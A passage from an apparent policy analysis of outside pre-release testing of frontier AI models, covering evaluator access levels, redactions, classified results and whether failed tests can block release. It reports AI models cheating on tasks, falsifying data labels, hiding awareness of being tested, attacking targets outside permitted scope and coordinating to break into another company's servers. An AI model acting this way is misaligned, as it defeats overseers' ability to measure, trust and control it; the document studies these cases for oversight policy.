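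If even this seems too risky, the evaluator can work on the developer's premises. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards that other industries already use with outside inspectors, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, supervised reading rooms and background checks. A secure test environment should also cut the model off from the internet and real systems while the evaluator gives it dangerous tasks.

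Classified tests are the main exception. Government specialists can't send secret questions about weapon design to a company's ordinary servers, so the weights have to be put on a secure government machine or in a commercial data centre that the government has cleared for secret work. OpenAI would accept either. The developer then depends on the government's security and can fairly ask for a high standard.

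Secrecy also protects the evaluator, because a developer that stores the test questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. METR uses some public models under a "zero data retention" setting, where the developer does not store what METR sends.

### What each level of access reveals

With the shallowest access, the evaluator queries the finished product as a customer would. This shows how well the safeguards stand up to tricks and persuasion, and it exposes nothing that the public won't soon have. But if the product refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. Usage limits may also keep the evaluator from running enough trials for a reliable figure. The evaluator can't always check the developer's claims either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card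 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on configurations that public APIs don't offer.

Testing a version with reduced safeguards shows whether the model lacks the ability to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. The developer can switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" model that was never trained to refuse. The evaluator then sees roughly what an attacker would get from a successful jailbreak or from stolen weights, so a developer that fears theft has a particular reason to want this version tested. This access is a considerable security risk, because anyone who obtained the evaluator's login could use the same version for a cyberattack.

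Access to a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer, helps evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is holding back. It can also help reveal cheating, which badly distorted METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Sol's was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. The risk to the developer of sharing the chain of thought is largely commercial, since a rival could train its own model on it.

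Fine-tuning lets the evaluator train the model further on examples it chooses. This can bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary questions miss, so it gives a firmer upper limit on what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for models whose weights the developer will publish, or that customers can fine-tune themselves. Their "grey-box" level of access includes both fine-tuning and the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator can use those probabilities to reach a precise estimate from fewer trials, but can also use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture. Fine-tuning carries a risk too, because the training examples that defeated the safeguards would help an attacker if they leaked.

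The deepest level, "white-box" access, lets evaluators examine the model's internals. They can study its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for patterns associated with honesty or lying, and alter those numbers to see whether hidden behaviour appears. They are also much more likely to find a backdoor, which is behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off and that ordinary questions would probably never reveal. This level brings evaluators closest to the weights, because enough internal data can allow someone to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can run these analyses through a restricted API, on site, or on a secure government machine.

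Under one proposal, the level of access would depend on the stakes. Testers might need only to query the model for a minor update, while a significant jump in ability might call for grey-box access. White-box access would be for cases such as those where the decision to release depends on the test result. Testers with the power to block a release would therefore need white-box access, which also carries the greatest security risk.

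### Models that recognise a test

Deeper access matters more now because models often detect when they are being tested. A model that does so may behave well only during the test, so a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

Access to a model's written reasoning can give testers much more reason to doubt a good score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo said that, given this and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour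 were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Written reasoning isn't enough on its own, however, because an evaluator that sees only text can't reliably distinguish a model that suspects nothing from one that doesn't mention its suspicions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have been worse at spotting tests, or it may have spotted them without saying so. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model's awareness of being tested was significant and "not always verbalized". Its researchers also studied the model's internals and found that Mythos 5 recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour less often than Sol's did.

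Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be fake. The institute noted that if Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked this out, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. The institute now directly studies models' ability to distinguish a test from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined how well four models, including an unreleased version of Claude, could do this.

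METR found Sol's fairly open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar behaviour. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out "requires deep access to internal systems", which conventional pre-release tests do not include.

### The access and time that evaluators report

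METR reported that it had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before the model's release in August 2025. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo had Astra for three days in 2026 and could read its reasoning on only two of them. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

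Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Short periods also reduce the value of deeper access, because evaluators don't have time to use it. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version tested may differ from the one customers get.

Documents can matter as much as access to the model. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR (2025) internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In early 2026 it shared an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, which METR (2026) then assessed. This openness has also led to criticism. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case about the risks of automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the sample size of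 an internal survey about use of the model, which was part of the evidence, and to the content and framing of the survey's questions. It would not have found these problems by questioning the model.

These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can also decline to repeat them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute before the model's release. A year earlier, Anthropic had said that government researchers received models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. Mythos 5.1 is available only to selected US organisations, but the institute did test Mythos 5, which was restricted in the same way. Anthropic had also paused some external cyber evaluations in the meantime, which may partly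 explain the change, though neither side has said so publicly.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI would guarantee

Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator would get the developer's most capable models and unredacted versions of its latest risk report and system cards, which describe each model's abilities and safeguards. It could also ask the developer questions and would be entitled to "reasonable responses". In return, it would have to maintain security "commensurate with the sensitivity of that access". The same duty would apply to any outsider with early or privileged access that somebody could misuse.

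These terms provide strong access to documents but are vague about access to the model. Access to the "most capable models" doesn't necessarily include a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning or the internals. Anthropic clearly expects some outsiders to have versions with reduced safeguards, since it lists them as an example of access that needs protection, but it doesn't entitle evaluators to them. METR's more precise example framework would entitle external evaluators to the most capable versions, "including reasoning traces and versions with minimal safety mitigations", unless the new model is about as safe as an earlier one or safer. A legislator could add those words to Anthropic's text without changing much else.

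OpenAI's blueprint proposes that the government provide CAISI with classified computing and that companies protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. It doesn't specify which versions of a model CAISI would see, although in practice measuring a model's capabilities requires a version without safeguards. Developers already supply such versions under the voluntary agreements, so a law that left them out could entitle CAISI to less access than it already gets.

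OpenAI's rule that a developer may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline applies even when the cause is a shortage of hardware. If the classified machines were full or out of order, a developer could insist on using them and then release the model untested. Delaying the mandate until CAISI is ready lowers this risk but doesn't remove it, because demand for secure computers could grow faster than supply.

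### The power to demand documents

Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators could ask questions but couldn't demand documents. They would receive the finished risk report and system cards, both written by the developer, and "reasonable" answers to their questions. The framework doesn't specify who decides what is reasonable. A developer with something to hide could answer every question without disclosing an important internal email or failed experiment.

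METR's May review illustrates the problem even with a cooperative company. The section METR reviewed relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal test suites and the survey. METR (2026) explained in an updated version of the review that it had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. An evaluator without such a relationship might not have seen it.

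Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this problem. Under one of its enforcement options, a government agency could treat it as a violation if the evaluator lacked the time or access for a proper evaluation. The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. Intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required evaluations would be illegal under every option. An evaluator that met with evasion could therefore complain to an authority with the power to act. But legislators might not choose the option that covers inadequate time or access, and an evaluator can complain about missing documents only if it suspects they exist.

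It would be better to give evaluators a direct right to see the records behind a risk report. British company auditors have a similar right under the Companies Act 2006, which lets them see a company's books at any time and require explanations from its staff. Developers could reasonably object that their records contain more valuable secrets than most companies' accounts do. Supervised reading rooms would meet much of that concern, and the right could exclude material irrelevant to the risks under review, such as customer lists.

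### When a security condition is sound

A security condition is sound if it controls how evaluators handle a model without limiting what they can find out. Screened staff, isolated machines and a log of every query protect the developer, and the burden on the evaluator is mostly time and money. The rules should also depend on what a leak would expose. METR sorts its data into published results, material from public models, access to private models or hidden reasoning, and highly sensitive company secrets such as training methods. Model versions without safeguards count as private. METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by codename.

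Such precautions are expensive for a small organisation. After its two incidents, METR hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time engineer and bought more help from outside consultants. There are already few evaluators, and a legal standard that only the richest could meet would leave even fewer. Some of the pooled funding that Anthropic suggests could therefore pay for a shared secure facility.

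The condition is no longer sound if a developer can use it to refuse access outright. If an evaluator's own systems aren't secure enough, the developer can let it run the tests on the developer's premises or on a government machine. If the developer allows testing only through the finished product, the evaluator could report that the model usually declines dangerous requests, but it would know much less about whether the model could fulfil them.

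The developer therefore shouldn't make this choice alone. A statute could list the model versions and records that the developer must show an evaluator, let the developer choose among secure places to show them, and have a government agency settle disputes within days. The testing period should start only once the evaluator has access to everything on the list.

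## What may be published: trade secrets, redactions and classified results

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept in principle that an outside evaluator's findings may be published. OpenAI leaves most of the editing to the developer, while Anthropic would have the evaluator comment publicly on the edits. Neither company controls what the US government publishes about its own tests, and the government has published very little about them since June 2026.

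### What counts as a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors don't know it and couldn't easily discover it by proper means. Much of what an evaluator sees meets this definition. A model's architecture (how its parts fit together), size, training cost and training methods could all save a rival months of failed experiments. Anthropic lists architecture, cost and size among the details evaluators should keep confidential.

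A model's failure on a biological-weapons test can't plausibly count as a trade secret, because a rival can't use it to build a better model. A lawyer might still argue that keeping the failure secret has economic value, since the developer would prefer to keep it quiet and a competitor could mention it in an advertisement. Courts have also protected "negative know-how", which is knowledge of what doesn't work, such as a chemical process that a company tried and abandoned. But negative know-how is valuable because it saves competitors from repeating failed work, which news of another developer's failed safety test doesn't do.

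The Clean Air Act lets companies keep trade secrets, such as a factory's manufacturing process, out of public records, but makes an exception for emission data. An AI law could similarly provide that the outcome of a required test, the risk it concerned and the developer's response are never trade secrets, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposes this.

### Who needs to know what

The developer needs every detail of a finding to fix the fault, and the evaluator needs the same detail to check the repair. A regulator needs enough to decide whether to act and to tell whether the published version is honest. The public needs to know which risk the test covered, how the model did and what the developer changed, but has little use for the exact prompts or the number of parameters.

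Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to limit what is published, but a much weaker reason to withhold information from a regulator. Officials don't build competing models, and a US federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying it to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. This duty also covers the documents that developers of general-purpose models must supply.

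Google nevertheless raised the issue when it signed the EU's code of practice in July 2025. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could slow the development and use of AI models in Europe. He didn't say which requirements he meant. Under the code, developers send the EU's AI Office full reports on their models, while the public gets at most a summary without the sensitive commercial information. Any trade secrets in the reports are therefore disclosed mostly to officials, who are legally required to keep them confidential. Google could still reasonably worry about hackers stealing the reports, or about officials later taking jobs with competitors, but better handling of the documents would address both risks.

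### The redaction clauses

The two American proposals treat the public version quite differently.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Security, trade secrets and "proprietary information" | Trade secrets, legal duties, and material harm to public safety, model security or national security |
| Limit on redaction | "Appropriate" | "Only as necessary" |
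| Marking of cuts | Not mentioned | The developer notes the nature of the redaction |
| Check on cuts | Not mentioned | The evaluator reads the full report and publishes its opinion of the redactions |
| Evaluator's freedom to publish | Not mentioned | General freedom, except for confidential information |

OpenAI's redaction clause applies to transparency reports, in which a developer describes its own tests, safeguards and release decisions. A separate clause covers CAISI's evaluations and would have developers "publicly disclose evaluation findings and how they responded". It doesn't mention redactions, so read literally, it is the stronger commitment. But the developer would control the disclosure, and the blueprint gives CAISI no express right to publish its own version. A developer could reduce a long, worrying report to a reassuring paragraph, and CAISI's staff would have no stated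 way to correct it. The blueprint also doesn't mention publishing the periodic assessments that certified organisations would send to CAISI.

"Proprietary information" can also mean almost anything a company owns and hasn't published. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI's categories are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". It adds that the yearly audit wouldn't catch excessive redaction, because the auditor would check compliance, not whether the report is complete.

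Under Anthropic's standard, a reader of the public risk report should reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all the developer's information. A developer could meet this standard after redacting every detail of the architecture, but not after cutting the paragraph reporting the model's failure.

California's SB 53 allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify their redactions as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. Anthropic's main addition to these requirements is an outside reviewer who has read the full version and can tell the public whether the redactions were fair.

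### What evaluators may publish

Developers sometimes require the right to approve an evaluator's report. METR disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of its report on GPT-5. METR said this condition applied to no other report on its website. There is no sign that OpenAI used this power to remove a bad result, but readers can't tell when a developer has removed something. Under Anthropic's terms, the developer would not have this general veto. The evaluator could also publish concerns about how the developer behaved during the review, including any stalling.

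The exception for confidential information needs tighter drafting. Evaluators would have to agree not to "copy, retain, or disclose" such information, but Anthropic gives only examples of it, not a definition. If the developer decides what is confidential, a small nonprofit may well drop a finding rather than risk a lawsuit. The ban on retaining material is also a problem, because an evaluator that has handed back its evidence can't easily defend a finding the developer disputes.

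Anthropic's framework would entitle the evaluator to the unredacted risk report but doesn't expressly entitle the government agency to it. An agency deciding whether to seek a fine or a ban might therefore have to rely on the public version and the evaluator's review. The evaluator could publicly object to a redaction but couldn't reverse it. The agency could perhaps treat an excessively redacted report as not "published as required", which is one of the violations in Anthropic's enforcement options, but the framework doesn't make clear whether that would count.

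### How much detail is dangerous

Some details in a test report would help attackers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 and warned the government, which then restricted the model. If the researchers had published their method while the model was on sale, anyone could have repeated it. A list of the biology questions that a model answered better than textbooks do would also show attackers what to ask it. Even a report that said only that a model had failed would help attackers choose which model to try.

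A developer that edits its own report has obvious reasons to cut too much. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed by a nonprofit that is suing for federal records on AI testing, lists investors among the people affected by secrecy. It notes that two of the leading AI companies were reportedly preparing some of the largest share offerings in history. A company whose model failed a test in the month before such an offering would be strongly tempted to classify the result as proprietary.

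Publishing test results without the methods would resolve much of this conflict. Suppose testers report that a model gave substantial help with growing a pathogen in six of ten trials, and in one of ten after the developer added a filter. This would inform customers and legislators without helping an attacker much. Security researchers often do something similar with software flaws, giving the maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. The same delay could work for a jailbreak, but not for instructions on growing a pathogen, which people could still use after the developer repaired its model.

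The July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suggests that developers can publish much more than they usually do. According to Protect Democracy, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, within about six weeks of the incident, explaining why its safeguards had failed. METR and Redwood Research, another independent evaluator, published their own analysis the same day. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

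OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the evaluators in, but it could hardly have kept quiet about an attack on another company. A failed test inside a laboratory harms no other company, so the public may hear of it only from the developer or the evaluator.

### Filing a full copy with the regulator

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes that developers file a confidential, unredacted version of each report with a regulator, and that an adjudicator settle disputes over redactions. A statute would also specify what a report must contain, how often it is due and where the developer files it.

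The developer would submit the full and redacted versions and give a reason for each cut. The regulator could then compare them, and the evaluator could challenge a cut that seemed to hide a risk. If the adjudicator agreed, the developer would have to publish the missing passage. Most reports would probably never reach that stage, because a developer that expects the regulator to compare the versions has less reason to cut too much. The EU's code already provides for the full copy. The bill that the New York legislature passed in 2025 would also have given the state's attorney general access to a developer's safety protocol, with redactions only where federal law required them.

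A full copy in a government office would be a target for spies, a risk the Council on Foreign Relations article warned about for an industry tester. It would also be a government record that anyone could request under the Freedom of Information Act, though the act's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies supply. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use by ruling that an agency does not have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The exemption less clearly covers findings by the government's own testers, because it applies to information the government gets from somebody else.

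Anthropic wants more protection for incident reports and would exempt them from public-records laws altogether. Developers would have 15 days to report serious incidents such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control that injures someone. The usual argument for such an exemption is that companies report more candidly if they don't expect their reports to become public. That argument is strongest when reporting is voluntary. Under Anthropic's proposal, reporting would be mandatory, with penalties for failing to file, although developers would still have some choice over how much to write.

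California also exempts its incident reports from public disclosure, but from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. Anthropic cites state law as the model for its federal proposal but leaves out the summary. A federal law that copied only the exemption could keep the public from learning even how many incidents had occurred.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

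All these remedies depend on a regulator that is willing to publish. In the United States, the main testing office, CAISI, has largely stopped publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the reported instruction to CAISI as a pause while officials put the June executive order into effect. The Center for AI Safety says the instruction came days after the order, which divided responsibility for testing among several national security bodies instead of giving CAISI the central role. Such agencies routinely classify their work, so that change alone made publication less likely.

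The halt wasn't complete. NIST's page for the office lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, two weeks after the order. Anybody could already download that model's weights, so the assessment is weak evidence of whether CAISI could publish a bad result for an unreleased American model.

Members of both parties have objected. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the office of Republican Senator Ted Budd, presents publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary in August because CAISI had also stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a decision that American developers' trade secrets can't explain.

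In November the office still had no permanent leader and had "stopped publishing its research", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The PBS News version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), uses CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and adds that its staff now report informally to a White House office. The administration announced in early August that the framework required by the order was finished, so a pause meant to last until the order took effect should be over, unless officials count later steps as part of the same work.

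The Commerce Department also deleted its web announcement of the May testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* found no official explanation. The deletion matters less than the missing evaluations, because journalists had already reported the agreements.

### The undisclosed August framework

The framework for government access to models before release also remains secret. Officials went through it on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). People briefed on the White House meetings described some of its contents to Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly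 define either term. It excludes open models. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) reports that the administration had released no test metrics, reporting requirements or details of which results it would disclose. Outsiders therefore don't know whether a developer that failed the review would be free to say so. The White House order provides for nondisclosure terms when developers hand over their models. It also lets officials share assessments from the classified benchmark with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't mention the public.

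There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American testers know how to look for. But Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms of participation and the legal basis, not the benchmark. It sued on 1 September after four agencies failed to produce the records. Its complaint cites a White House official who acknowledged in August that the material was unclassified but said that didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

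The government's later explanation is hard to reconcile with that remark. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The office withheld it partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which applies only to properly classified information. Either at least part of the framework was classified after the official spoke, or the official was wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question.

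Most of the other records are emails to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" that may have early access to a model. The government withheld these partly as confidential commercial information, because it had drawn the names from the developers' customer lists. Withholding the names conceals both the developers' customers and the government's choices, so nobody outside can check whether officials chose the partners fairly.

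Critics with different political views have objected to the secrecy. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations signed a letter asking for the text. Fortune (2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." In the same article, Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, complained that the administration was moving towards a more arbitrary and burdensome approach than its predecessor's.

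### When publication is the only penalty

Secrecy is most harmful under a proposal like OpenAI's, in which CAISI couldn't block a release. A developer could lawfully release a model that failed testing, and wouldn't be fined for the failure alone. OpenAI does want enforceable consequences for companies that break their transparency, reporting and safety obligations, so a developer that hid a finding it had to disclose would risk a penalty. But if the law let the developer redact that finding, it would risk no penalty, and the mandate would have no force.

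Classified tests create the same problem even when the developer is honest. If CAISI tested models on classified computers, as OpenAI wants, the government could classify some of the findings. The developer couldn't legally publish those findings, and CAISI couldn't stop the model's release, so the public wouldn't learn about them. In other fields, Congress often requires an unclassified report with a classified annex. CAISI could similarly publish a page on the day of release that named the risk, the outcome and any recommendation the developer had rejected, while keeping the test questions and answers secret.

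If legislators chose one of the stronger enforcement options in Anthropic's framework, an agency could act on a failure the public never heard about. Secrecy would then be less of a safety problem, but it would make favouritism harder to detect. Anthropic wants the agency to hold models of equal capability to the same standard, and outsiders can't check that without seeing the models' results.

Publication can also put commercial pressure on a developer. PYMNTS expects that banks and other regulated companies may treat the federal review as something like a seal of inspection, although it is voluntary. A bank that read about a failed test could choose another supplier or demand better safeguards. If the results were secret, the bank might learn only that the developer took part. If it mistook participation for approval, even a model that did badly would become easier to sell.

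## Whether a failed test can stop a release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis disagree about blocking power, meaning the legal authority to forbid, delay or reverse a release. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, although none of their proposals was law.

### Five consequences of a bad result

A law can respond to a bad test result in five ways, from weakest to strongest:

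- Advice: the evaluator recommends changes, and the developer may ignore them.
- Forced disclosure: the developer may release the model but must publish the result.
- Fines: the developer may have to pay for releasing the model, but nobody takes it off the market.
- A court order: an agency asks a judge to forbid or reverse the release.
- An agency ban: officials forbid or reverse the release themselves, and a developer that disagrees has to challenge them.

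A court order and an agency ban can both stop a release, but a ban usually keeps the model off the market while the developer appeals. When an agency has to seek a court order, the developer can usually go on selling the model until the judge rules, unless the judge grants a temporary order. This difference matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights, because no later ruling can recall them.

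### What OpenAI and Hassabis would allow

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI's job would be to "recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". The company also wants the law to enforce "safety obligations", which include implementing appropriate safeguards and explaining why the remaining risks are under control. A regulator could argue that a developer that ignored CAISI's advice had broken these obligations. But the blueprint doesn't say who would judge whether safeguards are appropriate, and fining a developer for releasing a model would be hard to reconcile with leaving that decision to the developer.

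The same document argues that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with letting each company decide whether to release its own models. OpenAI seems to favor a gradual approach in which CAISI takes on new responsibilities as its expertise grows, so Congress could add the power to block releases later. But the blueprint doesn't propose that power or describe what evidence would justify it.

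OpenAI suggests one commercial penalty. Federal agencies would have to keep frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation off government devices, and could not buy products that relied on those systems for sensitive work. As written, the ban covers unevaluated models, so a model that did badly in its evaluation might still qualify. Extending the ban to models with serious unresolved findings would be a small change, and it would give failure a commercial consequence even without a veto on release.

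Hassabis proposes starting with voluntary review. Once the assessment protocol had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before anyone could deploy them in the US market. This would be stricter than banning only models that fail, because models that had not finished testing would also have to wait.

Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the protocol was good enough. If the companies that fund the standards body had a say, they could keep review voluntary for years by finding fault with the tests. The essay also gives no pass mark or route of appeal. After release, developers would "work with the Standards Body" on critical vulnerabilities, but this promise to cooperate gives the body no power to withdraw a model. Yet Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies, which would be a much larger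 step than stopping one product.

### Anthropic's list of options

Amodei calls for unsafe releases to be "blocked or reversed", but the proposals that immediately follow are softer. They would give the government power to "block or deter" deployment, so a legislature could satisfy them by choosing only fines, which deter a release without blocking it.

Anthropic's framework offers "possible approaches" to blocking a release. An agency would look for four violations. Three are procedural: missing reports, an unsuitable evaluator, and an evaluator without enough time or access. The fourth occurs when the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation finds that the models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards on. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in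 extreme cases, limits on the use of models already released.

Read literally, none of these remedies stops a developer from launching a model that has failed a test. The substantive violation concerns models as deployed, the ban applies to "further" models, and the power over models already in use is for extreme cases. A developer that knows about a bad result could therefore launch first and face the agency afterwards. Anthropic may not intend this, since it describes the remedies together as a way to block or deter unsafe models. A legislator could fix this by extending the violation to models "as the developer plans to deploy them".

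The framework also offers several protections against overreach:

- The agency could have to sue for every remedy. In cases of imminent catastrophic risk, temporary measures could apply at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.
- Under what Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk, only on the listed violations.
- It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge a remedy in an expedited court process.

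Limiting officials' discretion would make it much harder for them to punish a company they disliked, but it would also make a favourable evaluation close to final. If an evaluator cleared a dangerous model, the agency could intervene only by showing a procedural fault or waiting for another assessment, and Anthropic's risk reports are due only every six months. Shopping for a lenient evaluator would then do more harm, because the most lenient qualified firm could end up deciding which releases the government may stop. Letting the agency order an urgent second evaluation, and act on the result, would address this weakness while keeping most of the protection for companies.

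Anthropic lets legislators choose how to combine these remedies and protections, and suggests they could begin with a lighter approach. Its mandatory provisions include fines, increasing with repeated violations and global revenue, for failing to conduct evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. They include no penalty for releasing a model that failed an evaluation. A law could therefore contain everything Anthropic firmly recommends, and publication could still be the only consequence of a bad result.

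### Models that never leave the company

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's deployment bans would apply to a model that only its developer's staff use. The risk reports would have to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale, and the framework elsewhere refers to models that a developer "deploys internally". That wording suggests that a ban on deployment could include internal use, but the enforcement provisions don't make this clear.

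Hassabis's requirement would apply to deployment in the US market, and OpenAI's mandatory evaluation would apply to public release. The periodic assessments in OpenAI's plan would cover powerful internal models, but the assessors could not stop anyone from using those models.

This gap matters for automated AI research, one of Anthropic's four risk categories. A developer gets most of the benefit of a model that can do this research by using it privately to build the next one, so a ban on sales might barely slow the developer down. Thieves can also steal an internal model. But a ban on internal use would be intrusive and hard to enforce, and a broad one could stop the experiments needed to make the model safer. A narrower rule could forbid certain uses, such as letting the model run research unsupervised, while still allowing safety work.

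### SB 1047 and Anthropic's change of position

Two years before its framework, Anthropic had argued against enforcing safety rules before harm had occurred. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The state's attorney general would have enforced the law in court and, under the version before the legislature in July 2024, could have sought large penalties even if no harm had occurred.

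Anthropic's letter that month asked legislators to remove most of this "pre-harm enforcement". Under its proposal, companies would write their own safety plans and be liable if a catastrophe occurred and their precautions had been inadequate. Anthropic argued for this mainly because nobody yet knew the best practices, so officials would probably write the wrong ones into law. Legislators then largely limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and dropped a proposed new state agency. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

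OpenAI opposed the bill outright in a letter the same month, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also objected. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Amodei now explains his earlier caution by citing Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework. He writes that when the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements, minor items could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. Revising rules is much harder for a legislature than for a company. He preferred transparency laws at the time because they would produce the evidence for better-targeted rules later.

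He says the risks have since become concrete. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities convinced him that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance. He expects biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps serious risks from autonomous AI not long after.

This is a good answer to the part of the 2024 objection that called catastrophic risks hypothetical, but a weaker one to the part about immature tests. Anthropic's framework calls the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young", and a danger can exist without evaluators being able to measure it well enough to justify a ban. A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations to that effect. The company is better able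 to afford regulation than it was in 2024, but its proposal would bind Anthropic and exempt small developers.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

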